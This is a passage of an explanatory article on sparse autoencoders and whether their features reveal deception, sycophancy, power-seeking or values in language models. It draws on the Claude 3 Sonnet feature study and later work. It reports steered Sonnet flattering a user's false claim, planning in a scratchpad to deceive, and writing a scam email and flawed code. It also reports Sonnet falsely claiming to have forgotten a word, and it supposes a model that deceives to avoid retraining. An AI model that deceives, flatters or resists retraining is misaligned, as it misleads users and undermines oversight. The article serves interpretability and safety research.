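# Sparse autoencoder features for values, deception and goals in large language models

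## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would count as finding a goal with one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a large language model. It represents the activity at each moment as a combination of a few active "features" from a set that can number in the millions. Researchers then inspect the features and name them. Some are named for ordinary things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or transit infrastructure, while others are relevant to safety. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, and found features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

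If a deception feature revealed a model's aims, an auditor could look for bad aims directly instead of waiting for bad behaviour. But a model needs some way of representing deception to predict the text of novels, fraud trials and poker advice, whatever its own aims are, if it has any. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of their features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The questions about SAEs are therefore whether their features show what a model aims at or only which concepts it knows, and whether a model could have a goal that doesn't appear among the features.

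### Directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture this way. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced an example in which earlier layers wrote information into a small part of the stream and later layers read it out. An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, so it can be thought of as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

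Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model represents a concept as a direction in this space and the concept's strength as the distance along that direction. One well-known piece of evidence is that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". The hypothesis may hold for only some concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes models that appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one.

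A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of whatever lies along its neighbours. Rare concepts interfere less because they seldom occur together. The researchers trained a tiny network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, it kept only the two most important. Once each concept was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

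This makes single neurons hard to interpret. A neuron supplies one number in an activation, and when there are more concepts than numbers, several directions contribute to each number. The neuron then responds to unrelated things, and a researcher who looks at the texts that activate it finds no common theme. Superposition may not be the only cause. Shi and colleagues note that two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other also look mixed if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. The remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons, but nobody knows the directions in advance, so they have to be learned from the activations.

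### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a paper from 2023, was among the early attempts to do this for language models, on small ones such as Pythia-70M. The method has changed little in outline since. In the form that Templeton and colleagues used, with slightly simpler symbols, an SAE consists of two formulas. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

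fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In the encoder, x is the activation and i is the number of a feature. The encoder row eᵢ is a learned list of numbers, as long as x, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The bias bᵢ is a learned number that raises or lowers this sum. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so fᵢ(x), the strength of feature i on this token, is never negative. In the decoder, dᵢ is the feature's direction in activation space, c is a learned starting point that is the same for every token, and Σᵢ adds up the contributions of all the features. The result x̂ is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned.

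Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make a loss small:

loss = average over many activations of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ )

The double bars stand for the length of an arrow. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes using many features, or strong ones. Researchers choose the number λ to set the balance between the two terms. Multiplying each strength by ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions. The loss has no term for deception or any other concept. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so a dictionary of 30 million features does not show that the model has 30 million concepts.

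The L1 penalty in this loss adds up the strengths, so the SAE can lower its loss by setting every strength a little too low, even when it has picked the right features. Researchers call this shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided it by replacing the penalty with TopK, a method that keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. The SAE then trains on reconstruction alone.

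*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, called JumpReLU. A feature often activates weakly on tokens where its concept is absent. An ordinary SAE can remove these false activations by lowering the feature's bias, but that also weakens the genuine ones. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold θ, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty counts the active features, regardless of how strongly they activate. Because this count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the method uses a smoothed estimate of the gradient near the threshold.

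### A worked example

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers, and a dictionary of three features whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Let each encoder row equal its feature's direction, every encoder bias equal −0.5, and the decoder have no bias. Suppose the model produces the activation x = (2, 0.5).

The first feature's value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The second comes to −1 + 0.43 − 0.5 = −1.07 and the third to −1 − 0.43 − 0.5 = −1.93, and ReLU sets both to zero. Only the first feature fires, so the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0) and the error is (0.5, 0.5). The squared length of the error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, about 12% of the activation's squared length of 4.25.

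Half of that squared error comes from shrinkage, because the first feature points the right way but has an activation of 1.5 where 2 would fit. The other half comes from the component (0, 0.5), which no feature captures. TopK with k = 1 and no bias would remove the shrinkage and give the reconstruction (2, 0), but the component (0, 0.5) would still be missing.

The error could also be much larger. With the first number fixed at 2, the second can be anywhere between about −1.7 and 1.7 without another feature firing. Across that range the SAE gives the same description, a strength of 1.5 on feature 1 and nothing else, although at the ends of the range the error makes up nearly half of the squared length. If later layers used the second number to determine the model's output, someone who watched only the features would not see it.

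The opposite problem arises when several concepts are present at once. Shi and colleagues use the same three directions to show that when all three concepts are equally strong, they cancel out and the activation is zero, as if none were present. No method can distinguish these two cases from the activation alone. Recovering features from superposition therefore depends on few of them being active at a time.

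### Scores, labels, clamping and probes

Researchers usually summarise an SAE with two numbers. One is the average number of active features per token, known as L0. The other is the explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always guessed the average would score 0. The part that the features leave unexplained has the nickname "dark matter", which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) put in the title of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

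High explained variance doesn't show that an SAE has found the true directions in its data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

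Another difficulty is that squared error rewards an SAE for capturing whatever varies most, which may not be what matters most to the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features to cover the area around a single direction, even though scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed what the model wrote. Presumably an SAE can also lack a feature for a small component that matters a lot to behaviour.

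Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers use automated labels. A language model receives texts that activate a feature, with the strongest tokens marked, and writes a short description. Another step checks whether the description predicts where the feature fires in fresh text. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well on these checks. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the overly broad description "the word *stop*" gets a high score. A more important limit for finding goals is that these labels only summarize input. The label "deception" means that the feature fires on text related to deception, not that the model uses the feature to deceive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, added a score based on how changing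 a feature affects the output, and found that it accounts for some features that the input-based scores miss.

Researchers change a feature by steering the model, which means altering its activations along a direction while it runs. Clamping is a form of steering that fixes a feature at a chosen strength s by adding (s − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ to the activation. In the worked example, clamping feature 1 at 5 adds 3.5 × (1, 0) and turns (2, 0.5) into (5.5, 0.5). The component that no feature captured does not change.

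A linear probe is the older and simpler alternative to an SAE. To train one, researchers collect labeled activations, say from 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in each activation. Someone has to name the concept and supply examples beforehand. An SAE requires neither, so it may find concepts that nobody thought to look for. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe that predicts well is usually taken to mean that the model has learned information relevant to the property. Finding such a probe or an SAE feature does not by itself show that the model uses that information.

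### Four claims about deception

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels, from "some decoder can extract this" to an account of the mechanism that predicts new behaviour. For the question of aims, a shorter scale with deception as the running case does the job. Someone who finds a "deception" feature might be claiming any of the following, and each claim asks for more than the one before it:

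1. The model represents the concept of deception.
2. The model represents its own present act as deceptive.
3. That representation helps cause the act.
4. The model has a stable aim that produces such acts across situations.

To count as representing the concept of deception, a feature must at least fire on many forms of it (a forged signature, a feint in football, a lie told in French) and not on similar things, such as honest mistakes. Philosophers tend to require more. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists three criteria from mainstream theories and says that ordinary probing supplies evidence only for the first, that the activation carries the information. The other two, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes them, require experiments. Removing the information should make the model worse at tasks that depend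 on it, and inserting it where it does not belong should cause a predictable mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, drops the requirement about mistakes, arguing that the capacity to misrepresent explains nothing by itself.

Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, shows how to test whether a model uses the information found in its activations. Probes could read the state of the board from the activations, but they might have been using information that the model itself ignored. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how researchers then edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's moves changed to match. A similar test for deception would be to edit a model's activations so that it misjudges whether a character in a story is lying. Success would be good evidence that the model uses a concept of deception,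 but not evidence that the model itself lies.

The evidence has to separate the model's own deception from its talking about deception. A useful test compares the same false sentence when the model has given the right answer elsewhere and when it doesn't know the answer. A feature that fires only in the first case, and stays silent when the model discusses fraud honestly, would be a serious candidate for a deception feature.

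Examples with trustworthy labels are hard to get, a problem that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examine in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Many experiments try to get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a part. In other cases the prompt seems to change what the model takes to be true, so an apparent lie is closer to an honest report. If transcripts are wrongly labelled as deceptive, a feature that matches the labels perfectly is evidence of something other than deception.

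A feature might accompany deception without helping to cause it. The direct test of whether it is a cause is to remove the feature in cases where the model would otherwise deceive and see whether the model stops. Damage to almost any part of an activation can disrupt behaviour, so the test needs a control. In their work on "amnesic probing", Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the directions that carried a property and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that how well a probe reads a property does not indicate how much the property matters to the task.

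Clamping a feature upwards is easier but provides weaker evidence. If a model lies when researchers force its "deception" feature to several times its normal maximum, the feature can produce lies, but it may play no part in the lies the model tells unprompted. Clamping may also just make deception a likely topic, so that the model writes in the style of a text about liars.

**A stable aim.** Something that causes a single act may be a reflex rather than a goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One can find out by changing the situation, for instance by seeing whether the dog still whines when its owner has plainly stopped believing it. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model that researchers fine-tuned to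 give wrong answers to any user named Alice is likewise giving a trained response to the name, rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

The same paper describes why this is harder for language models than for dogs. We can infer what an animal believes from what it does because we already have a fair idea of what it wants, usually food, safety or a mate. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. Evidence for a goal would therefore have to come from many situations, chosen so that the goal calls for different actions in each. For example, a model that deceives to avoid retraining should be honest when honesty serves that goal better. Deception would be the means, so a deception feature is probably the wrong place to look for the goal. Whatever represents the outcome is a better candidate, and editing it would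 have to change behaviour in all those situations in the way we would predict if it represented the goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method for this exists. Their own attempt combines behaviour with probes in a very simple setting, where GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moves through a grid towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, as one would expect if the goal guided it rather than the layout. But when the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. Probes on the activations recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves mostly agreed with that map. This is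 the right combination of evidence, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had written the goal into the prompt, and an auditor searching for a goal that nobody intended would not.

There may not even be a feature for the auditor to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to open a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program need not represent the concept "discovered attack", because the search can produce each one afresh. They doubt that language models work in quite this way. But if a model's goal were this kind of pattern, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no feature for the goal.

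## Which features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking were found in Claude 3 Sonnet?

Templeton and colleagues published their study in May 2024, two months after Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet. Earlier work on sparse autoencoders had used much smaller models, including a single-layer model at Anthropic, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. It worked on Sonnet, and the paper lists about 90 features that might matter for safety. Ten are listed under deception and social manipulation and seven under power-seeking. Others concern topics such as biological weapons, racism and the dangers of AI. Artificially activating some of these features changed what the model wrote, often dramatically. None of the experiments tested whether Sonnet had a deceptive or power-seeking aim.

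### The model and the three dictionaries

The researchers studied the finished model that customers were using, not the pretrained model Anthropic had built it from. They recorded activations in the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream also took less computation to work with than other parts of the model, and it can combine parts of a concept that are spread across several earlier layers.

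The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest therefore had about 12 million working features. Even this set was incomplete, since Sonnet could name things for which the researchers found no feature.

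The SAEs were trained on text similar to Sonnet's pretraining text. This text included no images and no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with customers. The features still fired on both, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to pictures of the bridge. The omission still matters for deception, because an SAE learns features for whatever recurs in its training text, and this text contained many lies told by other people but presumably none that Sonnet had told a user. If Sonnet had a direction specific to misleading its own users, these SAEs were unlikely to include it.

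### How well a label can fit

The researchers measured specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature fires, for four simple features. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated roughly 1,000 activating examples for each feature. Strong activations all fitted the label well, but weak ones fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

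Sensitivity is whether a feature fires when its concept is present, and the researchers said they had no rigorous way to measure it at scale. Anyone monitoring a model for deception would need to know a feature's sensitivity, because a feature could fire only on deception and still miss most of it. If so, the feature not firing would be only weak evidence that the model was being honest.

The most thoroughly examined feature fires on errors in computer code and is unrelated to deception. Templeton and colleagues first saw it respond to a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in Python, then found that it did the same in two other languages. It did not fire when the same misspelling appeared in walking directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero, so it wasn't limited to typos. When the researchers clamped it to three times its observed maximum, Sonnet responded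 to correct code with an invented error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value, Sonnet gave the output that the misspelt code would have produced without the typo.

The varied examples, near misses, and changes in both directions are good evidence that the model represents code errors and can use the representation. For most of the deception and power-seeking features, however, the paper gives only a label and some example texts. For a few, it adds a steering experiment.

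### Searching millions of features

To find the features that interested them, the researchers used four methods.

The simplest way to find relevant features was to give the model a single prompt about a concept and look at the features that fired most strongly. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Automated labels made these lists quick to read.

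The strongest features on a prompt often concern its grammar or punctuation, so the researchers also used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They frequently added negative prompts, on which the feature had to be inactive. To search for features related to AI deception, for example, they mention asking Claude to write many different stories about AIs pretending to be good. For unsafe code, they also trained a simple classifier on the feature activations to find which features best separated secure programs from vulnerable ones.

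Another method is to start from a known feature and look at others whose directions point almost the same way. These neighbours tend to have related meanings. In its summary of the research, Anthropic reported finding features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" near a feature for inner conflict.

These three methods find features that fire on a topic, but a feature can fire strongly without affecting what the model writes next. Attribution, the remaining method, estimates that effect. Take two possible next tokens and the difference between the scores that the model gives them. In the symbols of the previous section, the attribution of feature i is

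fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

where g is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the difference in scores would change if each number in the activation x changed slightly. The product estimates how much of the model's preference for one token over the other depends on the feature. It is only an estimate because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. The exact method is ablation, which means setting the feature to zero and running the model again, but this takes a separate run for every feature and token.

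Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, and compared "Sacramento" with "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are steps a person might go through to find the answer. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th strongest on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Across this example and another, the effect of removing a feature correlated at about 0.8 with its attribution but only 0.12 with its strength. Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a favourable example, and that on some other prompts the method found no features for intermediate steps.

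So how strongly a deception feature fires may be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. The researchers also asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine and used attribution to find the features behind the word "cannot" in its refusal. The top one was a general feature for harm, which fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Someone who saw only that this feature was active might have worried about the model, but the feature was helping it to refuse.

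### What the features respond to

The table describes the main features for sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, with examples from the texts that activate them most strongly.

| Feature | Texts that activate it |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | Dialogue that flatters emperors and masters, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" |
| Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | People replying that they are orphans too, or have braces too |
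| Sarcastic praise | Forum comments mocking somebody's massive intellect |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Black operations, donations under a false name, secret court orders |
| Influence and manipulation | Advice on staying on your boss's radar or getting back into someone's good graces |
| Treacherous turns | Companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market, a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession |
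| Biding time and hiding strength | Avengers who wait for years, armies that are not yet strong enough |
| Self-improving AI | Speculation about AI that programs better AI |

The longer list has features for people who fool others, institutions that mislead the public, getting close to someone for an ulterior motive, and "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath". Its power-seeking features include the desire to seize power, world domination, political revolution and villains' plots to take over the world.

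Nearly all of these texts, which come from web pages, forums and what look like film subtitles, describe what somebody else does or might do. They support the claim that Sonnet represents the concepts. The treacherous-turn feature is fairly impressive because it fires on both a broken plea bargain and a website that fills up with adverts, which have few words in common. Some of the code features respond to an even wider range of inputs. The one for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

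Some of the labels are more alarming than the texts that activate the features. Donating under a false name is secretive but not sinister, and the manipulation feature fires on career advice. The labels also vary within the paper. The same feature is called "Developing biological weapons" in one place and described as "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in another, though a public health official could write text that fits the second description. The empathy feature is listed once under sycophancy and once under deception and social manipulation, although saying "I have braces, too" need not be sycophantic or deceptive. What a feature seems to reveal about a model therefore depends partly on who names it and which list it goes into.

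These features are unsurprising, as Templeton and colleagues say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) argues in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* that any model that predicts human text well must have them. If so, an auditor who finds a deception feature learns almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

Many features respond both to a concept in the abstract and to concrete instances of it, which encouraged the researchers. For example, the feature for security vulnerabilities fires on discussions of vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. The researchers hoped that if an SAE's training text includes abstract discussion of a danger, the resulting feature will also fire on real instances. That may well be true, and it would help detect forms of deception that no one has seen before. But a feature that responds to both is less useful for telling whether a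 model is deceiving anyone, because it may fire just as readily when the model explains what a lie is.

### Forcing the features on

Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet by clamping one feature at a time at every token. They usually set it to between minus ten and plus ten times the highest strength they had seen it reach in the training text. At around a hundred times that maximum, the model tended to break down, for example by repeating a single token forever.

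The best-known result was harmless. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Sonnet said that it was the bridge. The safety-relevant features worked in a similar way:

- **Sycophantic praise, at five times its maximum.** A user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replies that the saying is old and well known. With the feature clamped, it praised the user's new saying as brilliant and called the user an unmatched genius.
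- **Secrecy, at five times its maximum.** The researchers gave Sonnet a scratchpad, a place to write out its reasoning before it answers. It used the scratchpad to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.
- **Scam emails, at ten times its maximum.** Sonnet normally refused when someone asked it to write an email requesting money. With the feature clamped, it wrote one asking for a million dollars.
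- **Unsafe code, at five times its maximum.** Sonnet wrote a program that set aside one byte too little memory for the text it had to store, a classic security flaw.
- **Hatred and slurs, at twenty times its maximum.** Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving.

These experiments show that the features affect what Sonnet writes. This was not guaranteed, because a feature could fire on flattery without affecting the output. The labels were based on texts the model read, and they correctly predicted what it would write. The false praise was also more than a change of topic, because Sonnet endorsed the user's false claim instead of correcting it.

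The steering experiments are much weaker evidence about what causes sycophancy or lying in normal use. They made a feature that is usually inactive on most tokens active on every token, at several times its highest observed value. Templeton and colleagues typically had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related features usually fire together, while they were changing only one. If they are right, an ordinary lie might involve many modestly active features, none of them decisive. The researchers used ablation on the basketball question, but for these features they report only the effects of turning them up, not whether Sonnet's ordinary flattery or lies stop without them.

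The scam feature also shows how little one can tell about a feature's purpose from its label. Anthropic points out that it fires when Sonnet reads a scam email, and that it presumably helps the model recognise scams and warn people about them. The same feature can also help defraud a user if someone forces it high enough. Anthropic says the presence of the sycophancy feature means that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

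Later in 2024, Anthropic described the steering experiments as qualitative and set out to measure their effects more systematically in *Evaluating feature steering*. The original examples show what can happen under steering, but not how often it happens or what else changes.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. The example texts are evidence of knowing about lies. The scratchpad experiment shows a kind of ability to lie, with a researcher manipulating the model's features. Studying actual lying requires examining the features while the model says something false without that intervention, which the paper does in one case.

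### The word that Sonnet couldn't forget

The researchers mentioned a word to Sonnet and asked the model to forget it. Without steering, Sonnet claimed to have forgotten the word. It cannot do this, because earlier parts of a conversation remain available to it as it writes.

One of the features active just before this answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. In ordinary text, it fires on phrases such as "I am so torn" and on descriptions of people in a quandary. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it couldn't really forget things. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

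Of all the results in the paper, this one comes closest to showing that a model represents its own present act as deceptive. Sonnet made the false statement without being forced to, and a feature that might plausibly reflect a problem with the statement was active at the time. This does not establish that the model knew it was lying or felt bad about it.

There are simpler explanations. The feature is for conflict, not deception, and an impossible request creates a conflict whether or not the answer is a lie. If the feature fires just as strongly when Sonnet openly declines other impossible requests, it reflects the difficulty of the request rather than the falsehood of the reply. Raising the feature's activation might also have worked by making Sonnet write like someone facing a dilemma, who would tend to explain the problem. Either way, the feature was already active when Sonnet gave the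 false answer, so whatever it represents did not prevent that answer at its normal strength.

Mowshowitz doubts that this was much of a deception. If you ask a friend to forget what you just said, and the friend answers "Forgotten!", neither of you takes it literally. He at first thought Sonnet was right to play along, and found it odd to treat this as a conflict with honesty. He later concluded that the answer was plainly dishonest, but only in the way that social games are. The answer also does not fit well with strategic deception as Smith and colleagues define it, since it is hard to say what outcome Sonnet would have been seeking, beyond giving the user the reply the request invited.

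This result is better evidence about causes. Amplifying two features, at moderate strengths compared with the other experiments, changed a false answer into a true one that included information Sonnet had just said it no longer had. These features can therefore influence whether the model tells the truth, at least on this prompt. But the researchers did not show that a deception feature caused the false answer, or that removing one would have prevented it. An auditor could find a feature that makes a model more honest and still not know why it lied.

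### Questions about the model itself

The researchers also looked at what happens inside Sonnet when people ask it about itself. They used questions such as "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?" and "How do you feel?", and discarded any features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for

- people who say they are fine, or give some other positive but insincere answer, when someone asks how they are doing
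- ghosts, souls and angels
- androids and other artificial beings
- an AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity
- being trapped or confined
- statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency
- employees doing their job in a service role
- fictional characters who realise that they are fictional.

Templeton and colleagues urge caution about reading this as a confession. They say that a feature for dangerous AI does not imply that Sonnet has malicious goals, just as a feature for consciousness does not imply that it is conscious. Sonnet might use the dangerous-AI feature when it explains that it is trained to be harmless, and features for emotions when it tells someone that it has none.

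The list of features supports the cautious reading. It includes one for AI becoming self-aware and another for statements that machines have no consciousness, and they can't both describe how Sonnet sees itself. Both subjects come up in texts where someone asks a machine about its inner life. Similarly, people often answer "How are you doing?" with an insincere "I'm fine", so the feature for that reply might only reflect what usually follows the question, and it doesn't show that Sonnet is hiding how it feels.

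However, these associations may affect the model's behavior. Another feature activates on dialogue and on various kinds of assistants, and especially reliably in Sonnet's conversations with users. When the researchers clamped this feature to minus two times its maximum and asked Sonnet who it was, Sonnet said it was a person who was there to help, instead of saying it was an AI made by Anthropic. The researchers speculate that the feature is important in representing the assistant character that Sonnet adopts.

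That is more relevant to aims than anything in the lists of deception features, since how a model represents its own role, for example as something like the rebellious robots of science fiction, could affect what it does in many situations. But an answer to a question about identity is not a goal, and Templeton and colleagues did not test whether any of these features guided Sonnet's decisions across different situations. The questions they left for future work include which features fire when people ask Claude about its goals and values, and which fire in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have trained to misbehave only when it sees a certain trigger.

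### Could a simpler method have found the same things?

Researchers had used linear probes for years to find directions for truthfulness, bias and other properties. To test whether the SAE added anything, Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked. For each, they wrote one or two examples that contained the concept and usually one or two that did not, subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first, and steered the model with the resulting direction.

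In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the simpler direction worked about as well as the feature. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and self-improving AI, only the feature steered Sonnet usefully. The researchers also looked at the texts that activated the simpler directions most strongly, but could not tell from them what any of the directions represented.

The comparison favours SAEs because Templeton and colleagues chose cases where the feature had already worked, which excluded its failures. The simple directions also came from a handful of examples, whereas the SAE had learned from an enormous amount of text. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that with more examples, other methods might do as well or better. The experiment supports a narrower claim about convenience. Once an SAE has been trained, finding a usable direction for a new concept may take only a prompt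 or two, and a probe built from the same prompts would probably be worse.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that the main advantage of features over probes is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In one example, the model falsely said it had forgotten a word. Someone building a probe for that case would probably have collected honest and dishonest answers, but would not have thought to include examples of people facing a dilemma. The features active on the false answer revealed that connection. Auditors worried about unintended goals need this kind of help.

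The researchers found most of the features in the paper by searching for concepts they already had in mind, and the paper shows the searches that worked. Mowshowitz wondered how typical these results were, and did not find this discussed among the limitations. He also summarises criticism from the researcher Stephen Casper, who objected that Anthropic had not shown SAEs to be better than existing methods at any practical task, and that it risked overstating the work's usefulness for safety. Mowshowitz thought this too harsh, since the study had set out to learn whether the technique worked on a large model at all. In the paper, Templeton and colleagues write that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

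## Do features for moral concepts and values change what a model does?

Steering a language model with SAE features can change how it answers questions about morality and values. Two studies have done this, one based on a theory of human moral concerns and the other on a broad set of values such as achievement and empathy. Their results come closer to a model's aims than most of the Claude 3 Sonnet results, because a value should affect decisions in many different situations. But both studies measured answers to questionnaires, not decisions, and steering can change those answers without revealing anything the model values.

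### Moral foundations in 14 models

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for these five foundations in 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

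The researchers used short descriptions of everyday scenes to find a direction for each foundation. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The control scenes broke a social convention without being immoral. Psychologists wrote some of the scenes and a language model wrote the rest, for a total of over 200 of each kind. Subtracting a model's average activation on the control scenes from its average on the care scenes gives a difference-in-means direction for care. Templeton and colleagues had compared this simple kind of direction with SAE features.

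The researchers checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundations. If the direction for authority matches what people mean by authority, posts with that label should score higher along it than other posts. They did score higher, but only slightly. In a typical base model, a random authority post had a 61% chance of outscoring a random comparison post, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty the chance was 56%. Both figures are for whichever layer separated the posts best.

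The directions were also arranged differently from what the theory predicts. It groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent the foundations in a way that aligns with human judgement. That seems too strong, though their results do show that models make some of the same distinctions as people, and that base models already make them. But, as with deception in Sonnet, the fact that a model represents these concepts is weak evidence of which ones it favours, if any.

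For four of the models, SAEs were publicly available for some of the layers. The researchers compared the direction d of each feature with the direction v of each foundation by cosine similarity:

cos(d, v) = (d · v) / (‖d‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. At each layer with an SAE, the researchers kept the ten features most similar to each foundation. GPT-5.1 then labeled these features and assigned a feature to a foundation only if the texts that activated it clearly fit that foundation. Five people who knew the theory checked these assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

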